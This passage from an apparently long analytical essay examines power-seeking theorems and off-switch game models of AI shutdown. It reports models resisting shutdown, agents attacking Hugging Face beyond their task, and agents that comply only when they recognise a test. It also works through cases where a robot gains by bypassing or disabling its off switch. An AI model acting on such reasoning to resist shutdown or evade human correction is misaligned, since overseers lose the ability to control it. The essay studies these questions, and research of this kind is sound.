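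Thorstad suggests that most of the results for the twelve models other than Grok 4 could be read as evidence against widespread shutdown resistance. This reading is reasonable when models had clear instructions, but o3 and GPT-5 resisted shutdown in most runs without them.

### An experiment that varies the training objective

A direct test would hold the environment fixed and change what training rewards. Suppose researchers place a small open model in a simulated office, with a prompt that names no goal. The model can either accept a request to stop or keep running and finish one of three jobs. The researchers create four training objectives, one for each outcome, that give a reward of 1 for that outcome and 0 for the others. They train 50 copies of the model on each objective, changing only the random seed, and count how many of the 200 agents keep running. The table gives three patterns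 they might find.

| Objective pays for | Agents learn whatever pays | Agents always stay on | Agents always stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | 0% stay on | 100% | 0% |
| Job A | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Job B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Job C | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| All four together | 75% | 100% | 0% |

If the agents learn whatever earns the most reward, most of them avoid shutdown for the reason the theorems describe, because three objectives favour staying on and one favours stopping. Agents that always stay on would avoid shutdown even more often, but the cause would have to lie in the starting model rather than in their rewards. A training process that produces such agents satisfies the retargetability condition only trivially, since no objective makes it favour stopping. A process whose agents always stop doesn't satisfy the condition at all.

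The researchers should also test the untrained model, and repeat the experiment with a meaningless label in place of "shut down", to see how much imitation contributes. They should score what happens in the environment, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did, and ignore the agents' explanations. If the agents had some influence over whether the request to stop arrives, the researchers could detect prevention as well as refusal.

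A second stage could test Krakovna and Kramar's model by introducing shutdown only after training. The model predicts that at least 75% of the agents will stay on when there are three new jobs, and at least 90% when there are nine. If the agents stay on because of imitation, the number of jobs should matter much less. Even a clear result would depend on the objectives the researchers chose, and it wouldn't show that the objectives developers use in practice are spread evenly over the possible outcomes.

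## Whether "most reward functions" describes the goals an AI would have

In June 2026, Thorstad, a critic of the power-seeking theorems, summarized the result about shutdown by writing that "it takes a very particular reward function to encourage the agent to shut down". This overstates what the theorems prove. In the environment he was describing, which has two rooms and an Off state, shutdown is optimal for 23.5% of reward functions if every state's reward is random. In a footnote, he quotes Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, who describe the informal thesis as the claim that survival and similar goals help with "almost any final goal".

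Readers who take the theorems as a proof of that thesis can easily go from "most reward functions" to "almost any goal", and then to a claim about what an AI will probably do. The first step exaggerates the count, because the theorems guarantee only that at least as many reward functions favor the larger set of options as favor the smaller one. The second step turns a count into a probability, which requires a premise about how AI systems come to have their goals.

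### Equal votes

Turner and colleagues compare their definition of "most" to a vote among the members of an orbit. They explain in a footnote that every member gets the same weight (the "counting measure"), although some may be "more empirically likely to be specified" than others. In their discussion section, they give a reason to expect such differences: "AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function."

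A formula shows what the vote leaves out. Suppose the agent's goal is some member of an orbit, and let $w_i$ be the probability that it is member $i$. Let $a_i$ be 1 if that member makes it optimal to avoid shutdown, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\Pr(\text{avoiding shutdown is optimal})=\sum_i w_i\,a_i$$

The theorem limits how many of the $a_i$ can be 0, but it doesn't limit the weights. If the weights are all equal, the probability is the share of orbit members that favour avoiding shutdown. Unequal weights can make it anything from 0 to 1, as long as some members favour avoiding shutdown and some don't.

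Turner and colleagues also point out that their results hold if we already know which reward function the agent will optimise. This does not mean that the theorem predicts what that particular agent will do. Suppose we know that the agent in the two-room environment gets a reward of 1 in Off and 0 everywhere else. The orbit has eight members, one for each state that could hold the reward. Under average reward, one of them favours shutdown, four favour something else, and three are ties, so the theorem holds. The agent still shuts down, because its reward function is the one that favours shutdown.

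The same is true of partial knowledge. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that the reward is in Off and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining states. The theorem compares her probability distribution with the seven that put 90% on a different state. Shutdown is less likely to be optimal than its alternatives under all seven, so the theorem's claim about "most" distributions holds even though it is false for hers. If her evidence is good, she should give the other seven no weight.

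### From a count to a probability

Suppose an agent can settle in any of 1,000 end states, one of which is shutdown (the numbers are invented for illustration). It maximises average reward, and no two states have the same reward. Shutdown has the highest reward in exactly 1 of every 1,000 members of each orbit, so weighting all members equally gives a 99.9% chance that the agent avoids shutdown.

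Now suppose that training has a 0.95 probability of giving the agent a goal that favours shutdown, and otherwise gives it a random member of the orbit. The chance that it avoids shutdown is 0.05 × 0.999, or about 5%. The table varies both the number of other end states and how often training succeeds.

| Other end states | Training never succeeds | Succeeds 50% of the time | Succeeds 95% of the time | Succeeds 99.9% of the time |
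|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 2.5% | 0.05% |
| 9 | 90% | 45% | 4.5% | 0.09% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 50% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 999,999 | almost 100% | 50% | 5% | 0.1% |

In this model, increasing the number of other end states from one to a million at most doubles the risk, whereas how well training works can change it a thousandfold. A success rate of 95% amounts to making each member that favours shutdown about 19,000 times as likely as each member that doesn't. Ordinary engineering often overcomes longer odds. For example, only one of the 3.6 million ways to order ten different numbers is sorted, and a sorting program finds it every time.

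A 5% chance that a trained system would avoid shutdown is not necessarily reassuring. If a company runs a million copies of the system, they presumably share a goal, so the figure is closer to a 5% chance that all of them would avoid shutdown than to a prediction that 50,000 would.

The model may also overestimate designers' chance of success, because it treats success as a single event that gets no harder as the number of options grows. Suppose instead that designers want shutdown to have the highest reward, and that each other end state independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of mistakenly getting a higher reward. With 9 other states, the chance of at least one mistake is 0.09%. With 999 it is 9.5%, and with 99,999 it is more than 99.99%. An agent that optimises well will find any such mistake, because it seeks the state with the highest reward.

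This argument is one way to support Turner and colleagues' remark, made without much argument, that it may be hard to specify reward functions that don't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking. The support depends on the mistakes being independent. If one mistake affects a whole class of states at once, the number of states matters much less.

### What failed goals look like

In his 2024 paper, Thorstad calls the missing premise "designer neutrality". The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent. Without an assumption about them, he writes, we learn at most that designers should use some judgement. He accepts that choosing a good reward function could be difficult, but thinks anyone who claims this has to argue for it.

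There is some evidence that it is difficult to give an AI the goal its designers intend, at least for simple systems. Thorstad describes a system that was supposed to stack a red toy brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the top of the red brick, so it learned to stand the brick on end instead. Another agent learned to cut down trees as fast as possible where they were plentiful, and then caused deforestation in new surroundings.

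These failures don't look like random members of an orbit. A random rearrangement of the brick system's rewards would favor a meaningless scatter of positions, whereas the actual reward was close to the intended one and went wrong in a way that makes sense in hindsight. Whether a failed goal leads an agent to avoid shutdown therefore depends on what kinds of mistakes people and training processes make, and shutdown avoidance could be more or less common than the count suggests. If the typical failure is an agent that cares only about its task, nearly every failure might give the agent a reason to stay on.

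Thorstad thinks more capable systems will make fewer such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He infers that systems with this much understanding are much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. He also notes that the known cases of misgeneralised goals often involve very simple systems.

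The exchange shows that the model knew what people would want, but it is weaker evidence about what a model will do in the middle of a task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly carried on even when they knew the attack was outside their task. A model can know what people want and not pursue it, and Thorstad's argument requires it to do both.

He also distinguishes degrees of misalignment. A system that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned but harmless. To threaten humanity, an agent would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that it outweighs that harm. It is fair to ask arguments about catastrophe to show misalignment this severe, but avoiding shutdown requires much less, because in the theorems an agent avoids shutdown whenever any alternative is even slightly better.

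### Whose uncertainty the theorems describe

Turner and colleagues describe the distribution over reward functions as "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function". It represents the uncertainty of an outside observer who doesn't know what goal the agent will have. The agent behaves optimally for whichever reward function it has. Thorstad instead presents the distribution as the agent's own degrees of belief about what its reward is.

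The difference can reverse a prediction. Suppose there are two possible goals, equally likely, and three places to end up.

| End state | Reward under goal 1 | Reward under goal 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Off | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An agent that is unsure which of the two goals is its own, and can't find out, should choose Off, while an agent that knows its goal goes to A or B. An observer can therefore be certain that the agent that knows its goal will avoid shutdown, even without knowing which goal it has. The formula for POWER only makes sense if the uncertainty is the observer's, because it takes the best result for each reward function separately and then averages them. Here the average is 1, which the unsure agent can't achieve.

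In the 2024 paper, Thorstad considers an "internal" reading, in which "most" describes how an agent with fixed credences will behave. He finds this puzzling because such an agent has no reason to care about rearranged versions of its credences. He is right, but the puzzle comes from assigning the credences to the agent.

His account has two smaller errors. His formula for "most" requires strictly more members to favour the larger set, although his prose correctly says "at least as many". The strict version would make the theorem false. For example, if every state has the same reward, the orbit has one member, which favours neither set, so both counts are zero. He also writes of "involutions", rearrangements that only swap pairs of states, but an orbit includes all rearrangements. In his example, involutions produce at most 764 of the orbit's 1,680 members.

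His main objection still holds after these corrections. Thorstad calls facts about rearranged goals "motivationally inert", because an agent "maximizes her values and not involutions thereof". To learn anything about real systems from these facts, we have to treat the other goals in the orbit as ones the agent might easily have had. On the reading he finds most natural, an agent that wants to shut down is lucky, because a slightly different design or training environment could have given it one of the many rearranged goals that favour staying on. If we trained many such agents, we should then expect many to avoid shutdown.

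The word "easily" is the problem, because two goals can be one swap apart in an orbit but very different in practice. In Thorstad's example, exchanging the rewards of Off and one state in the right-hand room changes only two numbers, but an engineer who meant to reward shutdown would be unlikely to reward standing in a particular spot instead. Many realistic mistakes are not rearrangements. If someone writes a penalty of 1 where they meant a reward of 1, swapping rewards between states cannot turn the intended goal into the actual one.

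The 2024 paper makes a similar point with an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Suppose the correct moral values of the four actions all differ, and helping has the highest. In 18 of the 24 ways to assign these values to the actions, an action other than helping has the highest value. Thorstad argues that this gives us no reason to expect harm from an agent with even moderate moral understanding and motivation.

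The count of reward functions is correct, but it is irrelevant to the behaviour of decent people, whose values did not come from a random draw. AI systems may not turn out to be decent, but to judge that we have to look at the process that produces their values, and the number of bad options is a poor substitute. The later theorem about retargetable procedures has the same problem, since it also counts every input equally.

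### How many states there are

The number of end states in a model depends on how finely the modeller divides the world. Thorstad's Dreamland example, which replaces Off with a network of harmless sheep-counting states, relies on this. With ten such states and independent uniform rewards, entering Dreamland is optimal for about 76% of reward functions. If the agent instead values all ten states alike, so that one random number sets the reward for all of them, entering is optimal for only 23.5%, exactly as for a single Off state. The environment is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about which goals are likely.

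The 99.9% figure from the example with 1,000 end states is just as fragile. It falls to 50% if the agent cares only about whether it is on or off, because the 999 running states then count as one.

Thorstad leaves defenders of the theorems two replies and has considerable sympathy with the second, that sophisticated agents would see that Dreamland's states are all alike. The second reply is the better one. An agent that wants to make paperclips values every state in Dreamland equally, because none of them contains any paperclips, so it stays out if it can make some elsewhere. But this reply gives up the way of counting that made shutdown avoidance look likely.

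Even if most agents did prefer Dreamland, it would be an awkward safety measure, because an agent that prefers it to everything else would go there immediately and do no work. Soares and colleagues found the same problem with a shutdown payoff that is too high. Developers would need an agent that enters Dreamland only on request, which is about as hard as building one that shuts down on request.

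However, the example doesn't show that agents with ordinary goals would accept shutdown. The agent that wants paperclips avoids Off for the same reason it avoids Dreamland. That reason comes from the content of its goal and would be just as strong if there were only one place to make paperclips.

### Goals that depend on features

When a critic proposed a model whose states include a log of everything the agent has done, Turner replied that people wouldn't want to give an agent random preferences over log entries. This is a sensible reply, but it applies equally to random preferences over a robot's exact positions or the screens of a video game. In practice, people reward things they can measure, such as points scored or problems solved. A more realistic count of goals would rearrange the weights on these features instead of the rewards of individual states.

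Suppose a household robot is always washing dishes, sweeping floors or carrying parcels while it is on. Each job has a weight, and the robot's reward at each step is the weight of the job it is doing, or 0 if it is off. There are six ways to assign the weights 3, −1 and −2 to the jobs, and staying on gives more reward than shutdown in all six, because one job always has a positive weight. If the weights are −1, −2 and −3, shutdown gives more reward in all six.

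So in every orbit where no weight is 0, either all the goals favour shutdown or all of them favour avoiding it. The second set of weights therefore breaks the guarantee that goals favouring shutdown never outnumber those that favour avoiding it. If each weight is independently and equally likely to be positive or negative, one goal in eight favours shutdown, regardless of how many states the robot can reach.

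This simplifies the question to whether the goal rewards anything the agent can get by continuing to run. A housework robot will normally have a positive weight on at least one job. On this account, a designer's ordinary choices make avoiding shutdown more likely to be optimal than random weights would. Designers are not neutral, as Thorstad says, but their choices don't always favour safety. This is Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, and it doesn't require orbits.

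Designers can also add a fourth feature, a reward for being off after somebody has asked the robot to stop. If all four weights are different, this one is the largest in a quarter of the 24 possible orderings. But a designer chooses the weights deliberately. She has to make the fourth weight the largest and make sure the robot can't gain reward by provoking the request. This reward function is easy to write down, but it is uncertain whether training would produce an agent that has learned the fourth weight along with the other three.

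Many people expect learning to favour simple goals, which would also make the members of an orbit unequally likely. For example, "be switched off" is a shorter description than "stand three metres from the north wall with the left arm raised". Suppose the agent's goal is to reach one favourite end state out of 1,000, where one state is Off and the other 999 are running states. Counting members of the orbit gives a 0.1% probability that the favourite is Off. If we instead give "off" and "on" equal chances, then divide the chance for "on" among the 999 running states, the probability is 50%. But "wash as many dishes as possible" is also a short description, so a preference for simplicity doesn't settle whether the agent would want to stay on.

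### Granting the random draw

Counting arguments about AI are older than the theorems. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a map of all possible minds, with humans in a tiny circle and "minds-in-general" filling the rest. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an intelligent agent could have any final goal. Both are good reasons not to assume that an AI will want what people want. Neither gives the probability that an AI will have a particular goal, because the size of a region on the map doesn't determine how likely engineers are to build a mind in it. For example, almost every possible string of letters is gibberish, but language models usually write readable sentences.

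Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants the random draw for the sake of argument and asks how much follows from it. He sets aside two doubts he considers fair: whether an intelligent system needs to have desires at all, and whether training it for a task makes a desire to do that task more likely than any other. His imaginary agent is called Sia, and nobody knows anything about her desires.

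He first shows why "most desires" needs a definition. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. If Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, for instance, gathering resources first would keep you waiting. Since both collections are infinite, comparing them requires some way of weighting desires. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by counting within orbits, which are finite, but this means choosing equal weights.

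Gallow gives each way the world could turn out a random number for how well it satisfies Sia. The numbers are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to be a given distance above that average as below it. He then asks whether Sia has a better than 1 in *n* chance of picking a particular act from a menu of *n* acts.

If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the acts are. Suppose that dying leads to outcome D, and surviving leads to A or B with equal probability. If Sia has no further choice, the value of surviving is the average of A's and B's random values, which is as likely to be below D's value as above it. But if she can choose between A and B after surviving, dying is best only if D has a higher value than both, so she prefers to survive two times out of three.

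Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave Sia more choices later, but none towards survival, resources or technology as such. The example shows how this fits with the power-seeking theorems, in which an agent that stays on keeps making choices. He stresses that having more choices later is different from surviving or gaining power, though a particular decision may involve both.

He finds two other biases, one towards keeping Sia's present desires and one towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose she has three acts available. The first leads to one certain outcome, and each of the others leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, with no outcome shared between acts. If the values she assigns to outcomes follow a normal distribution, she picks the certain act 36.6% of the time and each of the others 31.7% of the time. A gamble's value is the average of two outcomes' values,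 so it tends to be closer to the middle, and the certain outcome is more often the best of the three (and more often the worst).

These biases are small, and they can conflict. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow told one commenter that he had "no idea" which would win out in the decision they were discussing. His paper concludes that the biases may give us some reason to worry, but don't on their own support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. This conclusion is stronger because it holds even under an assumption that favours Bostrom's claim.

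Gallow's assumptions are still open to question. When people objected to his probability distribution over desires, he asked which one they would use instead. He had chosen the most natural one he could find, and said he was trying to be charitable to the instrumental convergence thesis. Anyone who claims that most goals favour power-seeking needs to say which distribution they are using.

His own answer makes the doubtful assumption that how much an agent values one outcome is independent of how much it values another. An agent that likes a world with 100 paperclips will probably like a world with 101 about as much. If A and B satisfy Sia equally well, she gains nothing from being able to choose between them, and the chance that she prefers to survive falls from two in three back to one in two. As with Dreamland, extra options matter only if the agent's goal distinguishes between them.

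### When the starting assumption matters

Tarsney uses random goals more modestly, to represent an observer's ignorance, so his random process favours no outcome in advance. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't need the values to be independent. Even if most goals would lead an agent to seek power, the argument for catastrophic risk, as he sets it out, also requires that developers will at least find it hard to be very confident, before deployment, that training has removed this tendency. He doesn't defend the whole argument, and says it is unclear whether reliable alignment will be difficult.

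On this reading, "most" describes an observer's beliefs before she has any evidence. Developers soon have evidence, since they choose the training data and can test the result. How quickly test results should change their beliefs depends on how well the tests distinguish the two kinds of agent.

Suppose an observer starts with odds of 999 to 1 that an agent would avoid shutdown when it mattered, and assumes that an agent that wouldn't avoid it always complies with shutdown requests. She runs a series of independent tests, and the agent complies every time. If an agent that would avoid shutdown when it mattered still complies with half of all test requests, each test halves the odds, and ten tests bring them to about even. If it complies with 99% of them, she needs about 690 tests to reach even odds. If it always recognises a test and complies, no number of tests changes the odds.

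The starting odds therefore matter most when an agent can tell that somebody is testing it, and many of the shutdown tests on current models were easy to recognise. An observer then needs other evidence, such as how the agent came to have its goals or what it is computing when it complies. Without such evidence, her conclusion depends on the odds she started with, which could be 999 to 1, or 1 to 1 if she had grouped the running states together.

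## Whether an uncertain agent will always let itself be switched off

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, January 2025) repeats a common summary of the off-switch game. According to its abstract, earlier work suggested that uncertainty about human preferences "acts to keep the agents corrigible, even in the face of human irrationality". The introduction adds that the agent must also believe that the human knows the true goal well. A reader who remembers only the abstract would conclude that uncertainty alone makes an agent defer.

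The theorem assumes more than an uncertain robot. The robot must share the human's objective, think its action might be harmful, and be able to get a free and correct answer from her but no information from anywhere else. Any of these conditions can fail while the robot stays uncertain, and researchers have analyzed most of these cases.

### A human who makes mistakes

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) showed that when an owner's orders are sometimes wrong, a robot that tries to infer her preferences and act on them can always do better for her than one that follows her orders literally.

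A robot can be more useful to its owner if it sometimes disobeys. In an invented example, an owner orders one of two filters on three occasions. The same filter is right each time, and each order has an 80% chance of naming it, independently of the others. An obedient robot fetches the right filter 80% of the time. On the third occasion, a robot that follows the majority of the three orders fetches the right filter 89.6% of the time, but it disobeys the third order 16% of the time.

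The gain depends on the robot's assumptions. If the owner changed her mind before the third order, the majority is out of date, and the robot overrules her when she is right. Milli and colleagues also studied robots with the wrong model of what their owner cares about or how rational she is, and how a robot might start to notice the error. They suggest that robots should decide for themselves when to obey but err on the side of obedience. An order to switch off is the same kind of evidence as an order for a filter, so a robot that shares its owner's objective will sometimes have a reason to ignore an order to switch off.

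*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* describes the role of uncertainty when the human is fallible. The human first sends the robot examples of her preferences. The robot uses them to estimate how much she values a proposed action, then acts, does nothing or defers to her. The table gives the results for free and costly messages.

| Human | Robot's estimate | Is deferring best if messages are free? | If messages cost something? |
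|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | Certain | Ties with the best alternative | Never |
| Never errs | Uncertain | Always | Only if the benefit covers the cost |
| Sometimes errs | Certain | Never | Never |
| Sometimes errs | Uncertain | Depends on the numbers | Depends, and the bar is higher |

As the third row shows, a robot defers to a fallible human only if it is uncertain. A robot that is certain expects that letting her decide can only make the outcome worse, even if the robot is wrong.

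Uncertainty is necessary for the robot to prefer deferring, but the fourth row shows that it is not sufficient. With equal stakes, a robot that is 95% sure of an action does better to act at once if the human errs 10% of the time. Reading the result as "uncertain robots defer" therefore confuses it with its converse.

The paper also reports 1,000 simulations, in each of which a robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only a single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred. The paper concludes that engineers should not build AI systems from models that fail to represent uncertainty. That is reasonable advice, since such models rule out deference to a fallible human, but representing uncertainty is only one of the conditions for deference.

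A robot may act without asking even if the human is perfect, because asking can make the human worse off. In the second version of Neth's example, a robot is 90% sure that its owner wants an expensive hotel. The expected value is 40.5 if it asks her and 40 if it books immediately. If the delay from asking makes her worse off by 1, the robot books without asking. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the original game's main results require human feedback to be free.

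### Beliefs that leave out the truth

The robot's uncertainty also has to be about the right thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns its reward function by interacting with a human. The paper describes situations in which programmers' errors in the reward function remove the robot's incentive to follow shutdown commands. The robot has that incentive only if a command gives it information about which actions are valuable, and a programmer's error can mean that the command no longer does so.

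Suppose a cleaning robot is about to throw away a pile of papers that its owner needs. Its programmers gave it two hypotheses, that a tidy desk is worth 1 to her or that it is worth 3. The robot is uncertain, but neither hypothesis makes throwing the papers away harmful. When she presses the off switch, it can only conclude that she has made a mistake, however often she presses it.

Even a tiny probability of harm can change whether the robot should stop. Suppose the robot gives odds of 999 to 1 that the action is good, and believes that the owner makes the wrong choice about pressing the off switch 2% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. After one press, the probability that the action is bad is 4.7%. After a second, if the errors are independent, it is 71%, and the robot should stop if a bad action would do as much harm as a good one would do good. But if the robot thinks that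 an owner who is confused once will stay confused, the second press gives it almost no new evidence.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a disagreement over whether a machine's deference should depend on what it can learn from the human, citing Milli and colleagues as calling this a feature and Carey as calling it a bug. Both papers agree on the mechanism. If the robot has a good model of its owner, ignoring her occasional errors serves her. But people mostly need an off switch when something in the design has gone wrong, and the fault may be in that model. Carey therefore argues for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for instance that one small, verified module works correctly, rather than that all the robot's beliefs about human values are right. He also found that simple attempts to build such guarantees into a value-learning system run into difficulties.

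Carey's later work with Tom Everitt, *Human Control* (2023), shows how much a guarantee can require. They call an agent "shutdown aligned" if, roughly, it never keeps running when it is certain that a vigilant human would ask it to stop. They prove that a CIRL agent has this property under four conditions:

- The agent can tell from its observations what the human values.
- The agent controls whether it shuts down.
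- The human doesn't request shutdown when it isn't needed.
- The agent knows everything that the human has observed.

The first condition requires the agent to be certain of the human's values. In this result, the agent stops at the right time because it knows what she wants, which is nearly the reverse of the popular summary.

### Information that only the machine has

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Andrew Garber, Stuart Russell and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* but kept the shared objective and the rational human. They found that the robot may still do best by bypassing the human.

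In the File Deletion Game, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has code written for either the old version ("legacy") or the new one ("modern"), again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. The assistant can run the code, decline to run it, or ask her. Code for the wrong version may fail harmlessly or crash the computer.

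| Her version | Code | Value of running it | Result if the assistant always asks | Result of the best joint strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Legacy | +3 | 0 (she refuses) | +3 (it runs the code unasked) |
| 1.0 | Modern | −5 | 0 (she refuses) | 0 (she refuses) |
| 2.0 | Legacy | −1 | −1 (she agrees) | −1 (it runs the code unasked) |
| 2.0 | Modern | +5 | +5 (she agrees) | +5 (she agrees) |
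| Average | | | 1 | 1.75 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code. She should then refuse on version 1.0, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and agree on version 2.0. Both decisions are right if the code is modern and wrong if it is legacy, so the assistant should run legacy code without asking. This is true even though the assistant is uncertain about her computer, she makes no errors of reasoning, and it fully shares her interests.

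Waiting could itself be a signal. If the assistant asks only about modern code, she can infer from being asked that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues describe waiting as implicit communication of this kind. In the File Deletion Game, though, the signal doesn't affect her decision, because she would refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0 even if she ignored it. The assistant's reason to bypass her therefore doesn't depend on what she infers from its waiting. The paper reaches a similar conclusion about its other examples by studying a human who ignores the assistant's choice.

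If the assistant could say "legacy" or "modern" before she decided, she would make the right call in every case, and always asking would yield an average of 2, which beats 1.75. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, there is an optimal strategy in which it always defers. But partial communication can make the assistant defer less. They construct games in which adding one possible message reduces the probability that the assistant waits from 1 to arbitrarily close to 0.

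Giving the human more information can also make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, all equally likely, she initially sees only the first digit. She refuses everything on 1.0 and 1.1, and the assistant does best by always asking. When she sees the full version number, she starts to agree on 1.1, where one type of code does harm that she can't foresee. For that type, the value of asking falls from 1 to 1/3, while running the code without asking is still worth 2/3, so the assistant stops asking about it. The average payoff for both players still rises from 1 to 4/3.

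Bypassing the human is good for her in all these games, because the assistant maximises the payoff they share. Whether to call this a failure depends on whether one wants deference for its own sake or for its results. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff in the model may not capture everything she cares about. In practice, she also cannot tell an assistant that ignores her because it knows better from one that ignores her because it is mistaken.

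### Other ways to find out what the human wants

In the original game, the robot can learn about its objective only from the human, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called an important limitation. A second source of information can give it a reason to disable the switch. Suppose that an action is worth +1 with a probability of 60% and −1 otherwise, and that the human judges it wrongly 10% of the time. Leaving the decision to her is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the robot could study her records and then judge the action wrongly only 2% of the time, acting on its own judgment would be worth 0.6 − 0.02 = 0.58. It can do this only if she doesn't switch it off in the meantime, so it would expect to gain 0.08 by disabling the switch instead of leaving the decision to her.

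The same difficulty can arise gradually, without any plan to disable the switch. Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, calls it the "problem of fully updated deference". A machine that is unsure of its goal has a reason to defer only as long as it expects to learn something from its operators. Once it has taken in all the evidence it can get, it will act on its best estimate of the goal, even if they protest.

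The process can be quick. Suppose the robot again starts 60% confident that the action is good, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot then gets two independent pieces of evidence, each 80% reliable, both indicating that the action is good. Each multiplies the odds by 4, raising them from 1.5 to 24, or a probability of 96%. The robot is now wrong only 4% of the time, less often than the human, so with equal stakes it should stop asking, even though nobody has tampered with its goal or its method of reasoning.

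Defenders can reply that a robot no longer needs supervision once it has learned what the human wants, which is true if it has learned correctly. But if the programmers made a mistake in the rule that turns evidence into beliefs about her values, more evidence makes the robot confidently wrong, and it has already used the same rule to explain away her objections. Starting the robot with more uncertainty doesn't solve this, because the evidence will remove that uncertainty. The robot ends up in the condition that *The Veto Variable* calls settled, in which it sees no corrective value in human intervention.

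The conclusion is weaker if the human's wishes can change. If there is a 5% chance that she has reversed her preference since the robot last had evidence of it, past evidence can't make the robot more than 95% sure. A human who errs 2% of the time is then always worth asking. This helps with ordinary tasks, where people change their minds, but less with a mistake in the learning rule, since the robot might misread her new wishes as well.

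### A robot that has no use for the answer

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth gives two reasons why an uncertain machine might not defer. It might not value learning what we want, and it might not be certain to learn it.

The first reason is about decision theory. Good's theorem about free evidence applies only to an agent that maximises expected utility and is sure that it will respond to the evidence correctly. In the second hotel example, suppose the robot hears the owner's answer but then chooses for itself, and thinks there is a probability $q$ that it will do the opposite of what she said. Asking is worth

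$$40.5(1-q) - 0.5q \;=\; 40.5 - 41q$$

which is less than the 40 it gets by booking at once as soon as $q$ is above about 1.2%. This is the same threshold that Neth gives for the owner's own errors, since it makes no difference to the result which of them gets it wrong.

The objection has less force against the original game. There the human's decision is binding, so the robot can't mishandle it. If she never errs, waiting gives at least as good a result as either alternative, whatever the action turns out to be worth, so the robot's attitude to risk doesn't matter. It can matter once she can err. For example, a robot that ranks options by their worst possible outcome would refuse to ask a fallible human, because she might approve a harmful action. It would switch itself off rather than bypass her, since switching off guarantees a result of 0. A robot can therefore fail to defer without resisting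 control.

Neth's second reason is likely to matter more in practice. People may answer carelessly, say what they think they ought to want, or have no settled preference. A robot that takes account of this will treat the answer as weak evidence, and may stop asking if it is already fairly confident. Neth's title is accurate because these are reasons to think that deference isn't guaranteed, not that machines will usually refuse to defer.

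### More than one machine

Dable-Heath and colleagues then tested the summary in their abstract in games with two AI agents. Each agent can take one of two ordinary actions or let the human choose for it. The human decides correctly only some of the time. They call a game corrigible if its only equilibrium has both agents letting the human choose. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither agent could do better by changing only its own.

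Dable-Heath and colleagues consider one case in which two agents are unsure which of two games they are playing, and in each game both have a best action that doesn't depend on what the other does. Their example is two industrial robots that don't know which of two resources to process. The results resemble those for a single robot, and both agents are more willing to ask the human when the human is more reliable.

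In the other case, one of the two possible games is like rock-paper-scissors, so each agent's best action depends on the other's. The agents sometimes became more willing to ask the human as the human became less reliable, whereas a single robot always has at least as much reason to ask a more reliable human. The result comes from computing equilibria for particular payoffs, so it doesn't show how common the effect is, but it does mean a designer can't safely assume that an agent that defers when alone will also defer when other agents are present.

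Dable-Heath and colleagues also studied an agent that defends a computer network against an adversary and might damage important infrastructure while doing so. They derived exact conditions under which this agent asks for human oversight. If it believes the human is fully rational and on its side, uncertainty about the relevant payoffs is enough to make it ask, however many adversaries there are. If the human answers at random, the agent never strictly prefers to ask, and if the human works against it, it never asks. With a fallible human, they expect agents to ask less often as the numbers of possible actions and adversaries grow, because each answer then resolves less uncertainty.

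### What the game was meant to show

None of this refutes the off-switch game. The paper's summary of its analysis attributes deference to uncertainty about the human's preferences together with the assumption that she chooses well. It also warns designers against giving a robot too little or too much uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to isolate one incentive that earlier models of rational agents lacked, and they presented uncertainty about objectives as a promising area for research.

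On this reading, the game implies that designers should build machines that treat a person's objection as evidence that the machine has made a mistake. The extensions add that a designer must give the machine a prior that includes the possibility of harm, keep the human well informed, make it easy to ask her, and make sure her answers stay useful as the machine learns.

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, take this approach to repeated interactions. At each step, an agent either acts or asks, while a human either trusts it or oversees it, and she can intervene only if it asks. They assume that the interaction is a "potential game", meaning that one shared quantity changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. They also assume that asking is a burden to the agent. They prove that if the agent benefits from acting more autonomously,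 the change can't leave the human worse off. They treat these conditions as specifications that a designer should meet, and don't claim that they hold naturally.

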